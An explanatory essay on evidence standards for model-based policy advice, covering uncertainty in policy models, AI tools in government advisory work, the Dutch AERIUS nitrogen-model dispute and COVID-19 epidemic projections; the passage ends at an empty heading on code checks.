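# Evidence standards for AI-based policy advice, in the light of governments' distrust of models

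## What is model-based policy advice, and what does an AI adviser add?

Model-based policy advice is advice to a government based on the output of a policy model, which is a set of equations or rules, usually run as software, that turns data and assumptions into estimates. Finance ministries use such models to estimate what a tax will raise, health agencies to estimate how far an infection will spread, and environment agencies to estimate how much pollution from a farm reaches a nature reserve. Officials rely on models because many decisions depend on quantities that nobody can measure beforehand or, in some cases, at all.

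Governments have also turned against their models, as the Netherlands did over the nitrogen calculations behind its permits and several countries did over epidemic models during COVID-19. General-purpose AI systems are now taking on some of the same advisory work, which again raises the question of what evidence officials should require before they rely on advice. An evidence standard is an answer to that question.

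### How a policy model produces a number

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance on sound analysis for the British civil service, defines a model as a tool for studying part of the real world, often by using theory and assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates. Another British government guide, *Quality assuring analysis*, counts even a calculation on the back of a napkin as a model, so a very simple example will do here.

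Suppose a city wants to know what it would earn by charging drivers £4 a day to enter the centre. Roadside counters record 40,000 cars a day, which is the input. Experience elsewhere suggests that each pound of charge keeps 5% of drivers away. This figure is a parameter, a number that sets how strongly one thing responds to another. The analysts also assume that the response grows in proportion to the charge, so £2 keeps away 10% and £4 keeps away 20%. A £4 charge would therefore keep away 8,000 cars, and the remaining 32,000 would bring in £128,000 a day.

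The mayor receives one number, but it is uncertain in several ways. *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses* (2015), a training module from the US Environmental Protection Agency, distinguishes uncertainty about the data, the parameters and the structure of the model.

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. If the traffic data are off by up to 10% either way, the true traffic lies between 36,000 and 44,000 cars, and the revenue between £115,200 and £140,800. If the parameter is uncertain, so that each pound might keep away as few as 2% of drivers or as many as 8%, the revenue lies between £108,800 and £147,200. The second range is wider, so the city would gain more from studying how drivers respond than from recounting the cars.

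Doubt about a model's structure is harder to resolve. Suppose a rival to the proportional model assumes that a fifth of drivers have a good train and will switch as soon as there is any charge, while the others will pay whatever it costs. At £4, both models predict 32,000 cars and £128,000 in revenue. At £8, the proportional model predicts 24,000 cars and £192,000, while the rival predicts 32,000 cars and £256,000, with no further reduction in traffic. Neither better traffic counters nor a trial at £4 would show the city which model is right, because both predict the same result at that charge.

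The distinction matters to the people paying for the work because EPA's remedies differ by type. Uncertain data call for better measurement and more sampling, uncertain parameters for more evidence behind the chosen value, and uncertain structure for better scientific understanding. Analysts can quantify the first two kinds of uncertainty. For structure, EPA relies on expert judgement and peer review instead, so the uncertainty that can do the most damage is also the least likely to appear in the reported error range. Adding detail doesn't reliably solve this, since a more complex model may capture more of the real process but needs more inputs, each with its own errors.

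EPA lists one further source of doubt, which is the use of a model in conditions it does not suit. The toll model might work well for setting a budget but badly for deciding which street gets a bus lane. A model's fitness for purpose is whether it is good enough for a particular use, so no single grade holds for all its uses.

Policymakers tend to expect certainty from scientists and to dislike uncertainty, according to *Defining uncertainty*, a paper on models as decision support. The paper argues that a better understanding of the different kinds of uncertainty would probably raise trust in scientists. The disputes over nitrogen and COVID-19 cast some doubt on this hopeful claim.

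### Forecasts, projections and counterfactual estimates

A model's output can be one of three kinds of statement, and a sound check on one kind can be unfair or impossible for another.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen. For example, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget analysis, forecasts that the US economy will grow by 2.2% in 2026 after inflation. Anyone can check this by comparing it with the official figure once that is published.

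A projection is a statement of what would happen under stated assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) budget figures are projections because they show the coming decade "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged." In January 2025, CBO projected $76 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year, assuming that the tariffs in place on 17 January would continue. The new administration raised tariffs, and the actual figure was $195 billion. That would be a very large error for a forecast, but the projection was never tested because its assumption failed within weeks.

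CBO (2026), the agency's yearly review of its own accuracy, shows how an agency can still check a projection. CBO adjusts the old figures for laws that Congress passed afterwards, then compares them with what happened. Excluding customs duties, the January projection of the 2025 deficit was off by only $13 billion, on a deficit of almost $2 trillion. The method is imperfect, as CBO acknowledges. Its main tables still count the effects of tariff changes as errors, because CBO often cannot separate the effects of such administrative decisions from those of other changes.

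Some critics think the distinction between projections and forecasts is an excuse. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, warns that its population projections "are not forecasts" and that its migration assumptions do not directly account for policy changes. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, called this "a distinction without difference", arguing in part that the two words have much the same origin. The etymology proves little, and the customs figures show a real difference. But the complaint has some merit, because planners who need to know how many people will live in a town treat the published figure as a forecast despite the warning, and it is hard to show that an agency was wrong if it never has to answer for its assumptions.

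A counterfactual estimate describes what would have happened under a choice that nobody made. After Congress passed a large stimulus law in 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, legislators wanted to know what it had achieved. CBO estimated that, in one quarter, national output was 1.5% to 3.5% higher than it would have been without the law. CBO states in *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* that the path the economy would otherwise have taken "cannot be observed", so no later data can confirm or refute that range.

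Counting what did happen does not help much either. Recipients of the money reported about 76,000 full-time-equivalent jobs for 2013, but some of those jobs might have existed anyway, and the reports missed jobs created further down the chain of spending. CBO relied instead on evidence from earlier, similar policies and on several economic models. A reader can therefore examine the methods behind a counterfactual estimate and how well they have worked elsewhere, but can never confirm whether the estimate itself is right. Unfortunately, politicians most want this kind of estimate, because asking whether a policy worked means asking what would have happened without it.

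### Language models, agents and the five jobs of an AI adviser

An AI adviser is a general-purpose AI system that gathers evidence, forecasts, analyses or recommends for officials. Most such systems use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model writes its answers one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question.

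Those internal numbers are also called "parameters", which can cause confusion. In the toll model, the 5% has a plain meaning that a traffic engineer can dispute. None of a language model's billions of parameters is labelled "share of drivers who give up per pound". The Government Analysis Function classes most AI as a black box, meaning that outsiders can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot easily follow what happens in between.

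An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model can output an instruction, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction, until the task is done. When the United Arab Emirates announced a two-year plan to spread agents across its government, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI models could now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", according to the Dubai Media Office.

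Officials can give such a system five jobs, and governments have got further with some than with others.

Summarising evidence is the best-documented use. Consult, a tool that the UK government built, sorts the public's replies to official consultations into themes. In a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the department responsible reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures overstate Consult's advantage, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The notes to the release give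 a fairer comparison using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so it did as well as the experts or slightly better. Checking all 50,000 replies in 22 hours would have left under two seconds for each, which suggests that the experts read only a sample.

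Consult is still in limited use. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027. Summarising also involves more choice than it seems to. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using language models to read documents. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so somebody has to make a choice that shapes the evidence ministers see.

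AI forecasters have recently caught up with the best human forecasters, but governments' use of them lags behind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete, reports a July finding that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026). The government uses on record are of a different kind. *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (Hunt, 2026) describes a plan by the Foreign Office and the Met Office, the national weather service, for AI-enabled weather forecasting, which is a different technology from a language model.

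Forecasters in the tournaments mostly predict whether something will happen, whereas a minister needs to know what will happen if she does one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and it is not yet clear how much of the AI forecasters' skill carries over to them.

Building or running models has the thinnest public record of an AI adviser's jobs. The Government Analysis Function notes that government analysts' methods now include machine learning and AI. The 2025 edition of its guidance adds a section on assuring black boxes, but it does not describe a language model building a policy model for a real decision. In such a case, an official might ask an agent what a £4 toll would raise, and the agent would search for studies, settle on 5%, write the code and report £128,000. The code would be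 as open to inspection as any analyst's, but the agent would choose the 5%, and a proportional response over the rival model with the train passengers, inside the black box.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using AI to make policy recommendations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* announces a Cabinet AI Advisor, which the Cabinet approved in September 2026. Its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the Cabinet and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. The ministers still decide, though at the same meeting they also approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions. This is the government's own description of what it has launched, and it includes no results.

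The Emirates are also using AI for drafting. Their Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to bring AI into the drafting of laws, and Middle East AI News reports that it sped up the legislative process by up to 70%, though that figure measures only speed. In Britain, officials used an in-house tool called Redbox to summarise documents and draft briefing notes. It had 5,330 users at its peak, but the UK government stopped developing it because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot had begun to offer much the same. Published reports with AI-written errors have already embarrassed those who commissioned them, so drafting carries risks even though it may seem the simplest of the five jobs.

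An AI adviser mostly adds breadth. The toll model does one thing, and its makers can list every assumption on a page. An AI adviser can pick the studies, build the model, choose the parameter, forecast the politics and write the memo in one afternoon. Because it presents everything in the same fluent prose, a checked fact and a guess look alike.

### Calibration, transparency and contestability

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. If an adviser attaches 80% confidence to fifty claims, about forty should prove true; if only thirty do, its 80% claims are right 60% of the time. This matters to governments because stated confidence affects what they spend. A city might sensibly wait a year to buy pumps if told the flood risk is 5%, but not if told it is 40%. An adviser that always quotes the long-run average can be well calibrated but of no use in a particular year.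 Checking calibration requires known outcomes, so the concept applies most directly to forecasts and hardly at all to single counterfactual estimates. Modellers, including EPA, use "calibrate" to mean setting a model's parameters from data, and a model calibrated in that sense can still be badly overconfident.

Transparency means disclosing the choices, data, assumptions and system behind advice in a form that outsiders can check. CBO (2026) publishes modelling tools, source code and technical documentation, both to help people gauge how its estimates might change if policies or circumstances differed and to support its own credibility. Such disclosure also helps the government, because an official who can see that a revenue figure assumes last month's tariffs will know to discard it when the tariffs change. The depth of disclosure varies. DSIT's public record for Consult gives the tool's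 purpose, the team that builds it and the post of the official responsible for it. A citizen can use the record to find out whom to write to, but would also need the replies and the themes to check how Consult had sorted a particular consultation.

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people and opposing experts to challenge advice and have it changed. In the toll city, a shopkeeper might know that the traffic counters ran during a week of roadworks, or an engineer might favour the rival model. Each needs somewhere to send the objection before the council votes, and someone with a duty to answer it and the power to rerun the analysis. Contestability also serves the government's own interests, though a government might see it as a courtesy to opponents or a delay. People who live with a decision often know things that the analysts do not, and hearing from them before the toll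 gates go up costs less than going to court afterwards.

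## Why did the Dutch government turn against its nitrogen model?

Some of the nitrogen emitted by farms, cars, factories and building machines settles on nature reserves, where too much harms heaths, bogs and other habitats that depend on poor soil. AERIUS Calculator, a Dutch government tool, estimates how much nitrogen a planned barn, road or housing estate would add to protected nature. Since 2019, even a few thousandths of a mole per hectare have counted. In 2025 the agriculture minister said she wanted to get rid of this "model reality", and the present cabinet plans to disregard small results from July 2027.

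Most of the scientists who reviewed the model thought it reasonably good but doubted its fitness for purpose, because a model that maps nitrogen well across a country may be poor at estimating one barn's effect on one hectare. Lawyers then had to ask whether that doubt should count against the farmer or the heath.

### From a barn to a number

Suppose a farmer wants to build a barn four kilometres from a heath in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected areas. The farmer's consultant enters the barn's location, source type and expected annual ammonia emissions.

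AERIUS then uses two dispersion models to calculate how the wind carries and dilutes the gas and how much reaches the ground along the way (Raad van State, 2025). (The Raad van State, or Council of State, advises the government on legislation, and a separate division is the country's highest administrative court in these cases.) SRM2 covers road traffic up to 5 km from the road. OPS covers road traffic between 5 and 25 km and all other sources, including barns. It takes account of the weather, the roughness of the terrain, the distance, and the size and type of the source.

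The result is a figure for deposition, the nitrogen that lands on the ground, in moles per hectare per year. A mole, a chemist's unit of quantity, is 14 grams of nitrogen, so 1 mol per hectare per year is 14 grams a year spread over an area larger than a football pitch.

AERIUS leaves out nitrogen that lands more than 25 km from the source, although it could calculate that too. It also rounds each result to a hundredth of a mole, so anything below 0.005 mol, or 70 milligrams of nitrogen, becomes zero.

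Suppose the barn adds 0.30 mol to the heath. AERIUS reports that figure with no margin of error. The authorities then consider the heath's critical deposition value, the yearly load above which nitrogen may damage that habitat. If the critical value is 1,000 mol and the heath already receives 1,500, the barn would raise the load by 0.02%.

Dutch courts assume that any addition of nitrogen to an overloaded area, however small, may harm it unless research shows otherwise (Backes and Petersen, 2026, *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*). The farmer therefore fails the preliminary check and needs a permit, which requires a detailed ecological study called an appropriate assessment. The EU's Habitats Directive sets a strict, precautionary test for that study.

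### Why a few thousandths of a mole came to matter

The law has prescribed AERIUS Calculator since 2015, when the government launched a nitrogen programme known by its Dutch initials, PAS. Under PAS, a project that added less than 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year generally needed no permit, and at most its owner had to report it. The government expected its other measures to reduce nitrogen enough to make room for these projects.

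In 2017 the court required the government to disclose the assumptions behind AERIUS, and on 29 May 2019 it struck down the programme. The Dutch court followed a 2018 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice and held that a government may exempt projects below a limit only if it has first assessed the total nitrogen from all of them. People who had merely reported their projects lost their legal cover.

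According to RIVM (2024), the national institute for public health and the environment, which uses OPS to map nitrogen across the country, the agriculture ministry then lowered AERIUS's cut-off as far as it could, so that no permit could let through extra nitrogen and then fail in court. The ministry, which owns AERIUS, chose 0.005 mol because that was the lowest value at which the tool still ran in an acceptable time. This cut-off has since decided whether farmers need permits, but it is a compromise between legal caution and computing speed, and nobody derived it from what the model could reliably predict.

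The government then tried exempting the building phase of construction projects, but the court rejected that too in November 2022. RIVM interprets the ruling to mean that the judges could not rule out harm from even a short burst of emissions, and that the measures meant to compensate for it were too uncertain.

In April 2023 the court accepted the 25 km cut-off as the best scientific knowledge. The cut-off came from a 2021 study by RIVM and TNO, an applied research institute. It is easy to see why this precedent would appeal to ministers, since a limit they had chosen themselves had failed twice.

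### What the reviews found

In 2020, a government-appointed committee under Leen Hordijk published two conclusions about the nitrogen models. *Review van eindverslag onderzoek Ronald Meester* (Petersen, 2025) quotes both. (Arthur Petersen, a professor at University College London, later proposed the disputed floor.) The committee judged the data, methods and models to be of sufficient to good quality, including by international standards, and fit for calculating concentrations and depositions. It then judged AERIUS Calculator not fit for purpose, partly because policy required far more detail about small patches of ground than the science could provide.

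These verdicts are compatible because they concern different uses. For national maps, a sister tool called AERIUS Monitor adds up all sources, and RIVM calibrates OPS against measurements at about 300 sites. Those measurements can reveal errors in the map. Nobody can check the estimate for a single barn this way, because an instrument on the heath records nitrogen from all sources together.

The Hordijk committee found that the uncertainty in the calculation was much larger than the cut-off of 0.005 mol. According to Raad van State, the committee still thought policy needed that cut-off for the time being, because many small emissions could otherwise add up to a large rise. Both sides of the later dispute could therefore cite the committee.

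Further reviews reached similar conclusions. In February 2024 an audit committee that Petersen chaired found AERIUS fit for analysing national and regional trends, but told RIVM to "refrain from using the AERIUS-tool for permitting". In August 2024 TNO and the University of Amsterdam reported to the provinces, which issue most of the permits, that the modelling met the international scientific standard but that atmospheric science gave no basis for any specific floor. They recommended targeted field experiments to reduce the uncertainty, which might make a floor possible.

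In *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofberekeningen* (2026), the state's lawyers (the Landsadvocaat) interpret the TNO study as confirming Hordijk's charge of false certainty. They also point out that Germany uses a limit of 21 mol, which is 4,200 times the Dutch one. Both countries have to follow the same directive, so at least one has probably based its limit on something other than science.

RIVM also compared OPS with seven other dispersion models from various countries. Ministerie van LVVN's *Belslisnota Kamerbrief Doorontwikkeling in berekening stikstofdepositie* (2025), a memo from officials to their minister, summarises the results. The eight models usually differed more on how much nitrogen lands than on how much is in the air, and differed most in very stable weather. OPS's uncertainties were similar to the others'. RIVM did not design the study to rank the models, so it does not show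 that OPS is right, but it makes it hard to argue that the Dutch simply chose a bad model.

A companion study varied the inputs of OPS, as in the sensitivity analysis of the toll model. The speed at which nitrogen settles had a large effect on the result. The results were most sensitive within a few kilometres of the source and least sensitive between 50 and 150 km. This is awkward for permits, because AERIUS Calculator works only within 25 km, and the projects that matter most to a reserve are often close to it. The memo warns that high sensitivity does not necessarily mean large error, since a model's results can depend strongly on an input that scientists know well.

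The statistician Ronald Meester was the harshest critic. In a June 2025 report, he argued that almost no quantitative claim about nitrogen deposition can be checked, and that science could not supply the answers policymakers demanded. He advised the government to stop using AERIUS, OPS and critical deposition values altogether.

The ministry asked Petersen to review this report. He agreed that officials use the results without margins of error, and that Meester's criticism holds for permits, especially when the calculated amounts are very small. He rejected the rest, replying that instruments measure deposition in some places and that AERIUS Monitor can be checked to some extent. He argued that without any model nobody could connect a source to its effects, so policy could only react to damage after it appeared.

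Petersen had an obvious interest here, since the ministry also asked him whether Meester's findings supported his own floor, and he said they did. But his main objection does not depend on that interest. Meester's evidence about single projects does not carry over to national totals, which can be compared with measurements.

### Petersen's case for a floor of 1 mol

A calculation floor is a threshold below which a computed contribution counts as zero on scientific grounds. In an expert opinion for the ministry in January 2025, Petersen proposed a floor of 1 mol per hectare per year, 200 times the existing cut-off.

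He argued that studies put the detection limit of instruments at about 10 mol per hectare per year, a figure that can be known only to within a factor of ten. He then went a factor of ten lower, to 1 mol, which he considered a safe value for many years. Below that, in his view, a deposition cannot be distinguished from zero with enough certainty, and scientists cannot establish a causal link between a particular barn and a particular patch of heath. AERIUS would round to whole moles, so 0.5 would become 1 and anything less would become 0, which is why the proposal appears in the debate as both "1 mol" and "0.5 mol".

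The argument relies mainly on Petersen's distinction between available and valid calculations. A computer can produce a figure of 0.03 mol for that barn, which makes the figure available but does not make it scientific knowledge about the barn. Petersen accepts the same tiny amounts in the national total because that total can be compared with measurements.

I think the weakest step is the one from 10 mol to 1 mol. If scientists cannot attribute anything below the detection limit to a source, the floor should, it seems, be 10. If caution justifies a lower figure, it isn't clear why that figure should be lower by exactly one power of ten. Meester pointed out that the first version of Petersen's opinion had accepted a range, and that its sponsor regarded everything from 1 to 35 mol as scientifically defensible. Petersen replied that deliberation and peer review had since allowed him to argue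 for a single value. That is a respectable way to reach an expert judgement, but deciding how much caution is enough looks rather like a policy choice.

### The Raad van State's reply

The government asked the Raad van State for advice on this floor in March 2025, and it replied in May. The Raad declined to judge the science, and its advice does not bind the court. But it did not find Petersen's argument convincing as a basis for permits.

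Its main point was that an amount too small to measure may still be there, and a model can estimate it. Every new source near a reserve adds something, so leaving out small contributions always underestimates the total. A floor based on a detection limit would also have to change whenever instruments improved.

The Raad van State added that deposition at a given distance is proportional to emission, so twice the ammonia gives twice the deposition, whether the source is large or small. It also noted that the relative uncertainty is the same for small and large sources. If the barn emitted a hundred times more ammonia, the model would calculate a deposition of 30 mol on the heath, which is above Petersen's estimate of what instruments can detect. On this view, the estimate of 0.30 mol is as reliable as the estimate of 30 mol, and the model's reliability does not change at 1 mol.

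This is a strong argument against a fixed number, but it will not be decisive for someone who doubts the model at small amounts. The Raad van State took the linear relation from an RIVM report on calculated depositions, so the relation describes how the model behaves. Even so, there is no obvious physical reason why a thin plume should stop depositing nitrogen below a certain amount, and Petersen does not claim that it does. He and the Raad van State agree that the nitrogen lands but disagree about whether anyone may hold a particular farmer responsible for it.

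The Raad van State's last objection was that courts might decide the floor was really a policy threshold, a limit below which the government waives a permit by political choice. PAS had such a threshold, also set at 1 mol. RIVM had already written that a floor and a threshold have the same effect on a permit application, since the result leaves out everything below the limit either way. They differ only in their justification. If judges called the new floor a threshold, the government would have to assess all the exempted nitrogen beforehand, and any protective measures it relied on would have to be in place already, with proven benefits. The Raad van State thought it far from certain that the floor would survive in court.

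### Two hundred small projects

Suppose that 200 projects near a heath each add 0.4 mol of nitrogen a year to the same hectare, 80 mol in total. With a floor of 0.5 mol, AERIUS would give a result of zero for each project, and none would need a permit for its nitrogen. A project adding 0.6 mol would get a result of 1 and have to go through the full procedure, although the 200 exempt projects together add 133 times as much.

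The total of 80 mol is still large after allowing for uncertainty in the individual estimates. Suppose each estimate of 0.4 has a typical error of 0.2. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the total is 80 give or take about 3. If they all have the same cause, such as a wrong settling speed in OPS, they don't cancel, and the true total might be 40 or 120. All of these totals are well above zero. It is therefore consistent to believe that a single result of 0.4 is too uncertain to hold against one farmer and that the sum is a serious problem.

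Rounding would also make the sum harder to see because, as Backes and Petersen point out, contributions of 0.4 can no longer be added up once AERIUS has rounded them to 0. The owners would not have to report their projects, so the government could not monitor the floor's effect separately. AERIUS Monitor would eventually detect a rise in the total, but would not show which projects had caused it.

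Two hundred projects on one hectare is an extreme case. A study for the provinces projected that the floor would cause only a very small rise in the average load and no increase in the estimates for 2030. It also projected meaningful increases in some places, mainly where livestock farms have room to expand under their other permits and only the nitrogen rules prevent it.

### Who bears the doubt

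Backes, a law professor at Utrecht, and Petersen tried to work out how the court would treat the floor. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that scientists broadly agree that AERIUS cannot reliably attribute less than 0.5 mol to a source, and concluded that the government might still lose.

The judges might ask whether anyone can trace the nitrogen to this barn. If nobody can, the permit decision has to ignore it, and the state must deal with the accumulated nitrogen through its general duty to protect the reserve. The court reasoned in roughly this way about the 25 km limit. The judges might instead ask whether anyone can rule out harm to the heath. Nobody can do that either, and a method that leaves out small amounts is worse at ruling out harm than one that counts them, no matter how unreliable the count is.

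The model's error is the same whichever question is asked, but the question determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the question is whether nitrogen can be traced to a particular farm, the heath loses unless the state steps in, whereas the farmer loses if the question is whether harm can be ruled out. Better modelling could reduce the uncertainty but not settle which question to ask, so several years of reviews failed to end the dispute.

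Backes and Petersen did not predict the outcome. The precedent of the 25 km limit favours the government, but its yearly failure to cut nitrogen as much as the law requires counts against it. They advised tying the floor firmly to extra measures that prevent local increases, such as emission ceilings for livestock farms, because the judges might then accept the floor whichever question they asked.

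The floor could also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Projects often offset their nitrogen by closing another source. Suppose a new road adds 3 mol, and the builder buys out eight small farms that contribute 0.4 mol each, or 3.2 mol in all. At present AERIUS rounds only the final balance, so the road passes. But if 0.4 mol is too little to attribute to a farm that opens, it is presumably too little to credit to a farm that closes, and the buyouts would not offset any of the road's nitrogen. In 2026 the ministry asked the state's lawyers, the Landsadvocaat, about this problem. They replied that it was a scientific question, and that the government would need a very clear scientific justification for whichever method it chose.

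### From "model reality" to emission targets

Femke Wiersma, the agriculture minister in 2025, belonged to BBB, a party that grew out of farmers' protests. When she asked the Raad van State for advice that March, she said she wanted to get away from "the runaway model reality that has us legally trapped", according to *Kabinet wil naar stikstofondergrens van 1 mol per hectare per jaar* in Pig Business, a trade magazine for pig farmers. Several reviews supported her scientific claim that AERIUS is unreliable for tiny contributions. But the legal trap came from the directive, the overloaded reserves and the court's precautionary reading, and would remain even if the model were perfect.

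When the critical advice came out, Wiersma (2025) told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur* that it was very undesirable for the state to keep calculating merely because it technically could. She promised to study the Raad van State's concerns but still intended to introduce the floor.

Her successor in the next cabinet, Jaimi van Essen of the liberal party D66, kept the plan but attached it to a larger package. Some members of parliament did not want to wait. On 16 June, Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s*, asked the government to raise the floor to at least 0.5 mol with the October update of AERIUS, and no later than 1 July 2027. Wiersma, by then a member of parliament, co-signed the motion.

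The motion overstated the evidence when it asserted "broad scientific agreement" that results below 0.5 mol should not be used. TNO and the University of Amsterdam had found no scientific basis for any particular floor, and the Raad van State had noted that Petersen's peer reviewers did not agree with him on every point. The weaker claim that AERIUS is too uncertain for very small contributions has much wider support.

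On 26 June Van Essen presented his package. It would cut farm emissions of ammonia from 2019 levels by 23% to 25% by 2030 and by about half by 2035, and set stricter rules around the most sensitive reserves, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nieuw stikstofpakket moet Nederland volgend jaar van het stikstofslot halen* (2026). The floor was to follow by the end of 2027. In the debate afterwards he refused to soften the plans and told parliament the package was "a coherent whole" (Gore-Langton, *Cabinet stands firm on nitrogen plans after heated debate*, 2026). He hoped for the support of about 100 of the 150 seats, but was still a long way from it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Stikstofminister hoopt op brede steun na debat* (2026).

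On 2 July the motion's supporters replaced it with a stricter one. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (Boomsma, 2026) demanded a higher floor before 1 January 2027 in any event, and argued that extra regional measures could not be a legal condition for it. October passed without a higher floor, and on 3 November the cabinet went against both points by choosing 1 July 2027, the outer limit in the original motion, and attaching conditions.

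Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the government's announcement, lists those conditions. The new targets and the measures to meet them must be final. The rules for the zones around vulnerable reserves must be in force as formal regulations, and so must specific measures against unwanted regional increases in deposition. Backes and Petersen had recommended something similar. Meeting these conditions might still not be enough if the court treated the floor as a policy threshold. The judges would then want to see measures already carried out, and the provinces have until September 2028 just to write their plans for the zones.

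The same announcement would change how the law uses models. The statutory targets currently depend on how much protected nature lies below its critical deposition value, which the cabinet calls a moving target. A bill now before parliament would replace them with emission targets for farming, industry and transport, to be met by 2035, with a first check early in 2028. The farming target would be in kilotonnes. In *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026), PBL, the government's environmental assessment agency, thinks the proposed farming target is within reach if drastic reforms succeed, though not every farm could afford the changes.

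An emission target is fairer in one respect, because a farmer has more control over how much ammonia leaves the barn than over how much nitrogen lands on a heath. It also lets the government judge whether a sector has done its share without using the dispersion model. The policy would still rely on models, since emission figures are partly modelled too, and a kilotonne less ammonia helps a particular heath only if less nitrogen lands there. Permits for individual projects above the floor would still depend on AERIUS.

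The Landsadvocaat, the Dutch state's lawyer, expects that only a ruling by the highest administrative court can confirm the floor. A farmer whose project falls below the floor needs no permit, so opponents have no permit to appeal against. The test case will probably start when a neighbour or an environmental group asks the authorities to act against such a project.

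## What did COVID-19 show about epidemic models as policy advice?

During the pandemic, governments used epidemic models for all three kinds of statement described earlier. Modellers projected what the virus would do if nobody acted, forecast deaths for the coming weeks and, after the emergency, estimated how many people a quicker decision would have saved. Public debate often confused these, and many people treated a projection of unchecked spread as a failed forecast. The forecasts have the best-documented record, but they did not answer the question officials most often asked modellers.

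### How a transmission model produces a projection

Most COVID-19 models elaborated on a scheme from 1927 that sorts a population into compartments. In the SEIR version, explained in *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Quinn, Connolly and colleagues, 2025), everybody starts out susceptible. People then become exposed (infected but not yet infectious), then infectious, and finally recover or die. To calculate each day's new infections, the software multiplies the number of infectious people by the number of contacts each has, the chance that a contact passes on the virus, and the share of the population still susceptible.

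The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. If R0 is 2.4, the epidemic peaks once 58% of people have had the virus, because each case then infects only about one other (2.4 × 0.42). Many people are still infectious at that point, so the virus keeps spreading, and in the simple model 88% of the population is eventually infected.

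Analysts model a restriction as a reduction in contacts between people. If a lockdown cuts contacts by 55%, each case infects 1.08 others, and 1,000 infections grow to about 2,160 after ten rounds of transmission, or roughly two months. If it cuts contacts by 60%, each case infects 0.96 others, and 1,000 infections shrink to about 665 over the same period. Nobody in March 2020 could say whether a British lockdown would achieve 55% or 60%.

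### Report 9 as a projection

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on the virus, known as Report 9 (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team used CovidSim, a more detailed relative of SEIR that simulates individual people in households, schools and workplaces. Ferguson had written CovidSim years earlier to study influenza.

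The team assumed an R0 of 2.4 and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, that 4.4% would need a hospital bed, and that 30% of those in hospital would need critical care. They also had to assume how people would behave, for example that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate and half of affected households would comply with quarantine.

The team projected that 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die if there were no measures or changes in behaviour, a scenario it called unlikely. A reader can roughly check the death toll by multiplying Britain's population of about 65 million by 81%, then taking 0.9% of that as the share of infected people who die, which gives about 474,000. The difference is unsurprising, since the full model treats age groups separately.

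The team then compared two strategies. Mitigation meant isolating cases, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it. It would halve the deaths, to about 250,000, but patients would still need at least eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide in a surge. Suppression added distancing for the whole population and usually school closures, switched on and off as critical care admissions rose and fell. With all of these measures, projected deaths over two years ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, depending on R0 and on how early the measures began. But distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

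The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the public nor the government would respond to the epidemic. People changed their behaviour and the government imposed a lockdown on 23 March, so the lower death toll does not show that the model was alarmist. The suppression scenarios were closer to what happened, and their projected death tolls look too low, since England alone had about 48,000 deaths by 1 July 2020. Even this comparison is loose, because the government did not follow the modelled strategy.

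A fairer test is to run the model with the measures that were actually taken. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) did this in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and found that CovidSim would have produced a good forecast with an R0 of about 3.5, well above the range in Report 9. Ferguson defended that range in a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He estimated that infections had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which he regards as within what the report explored.

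### What the code checks established

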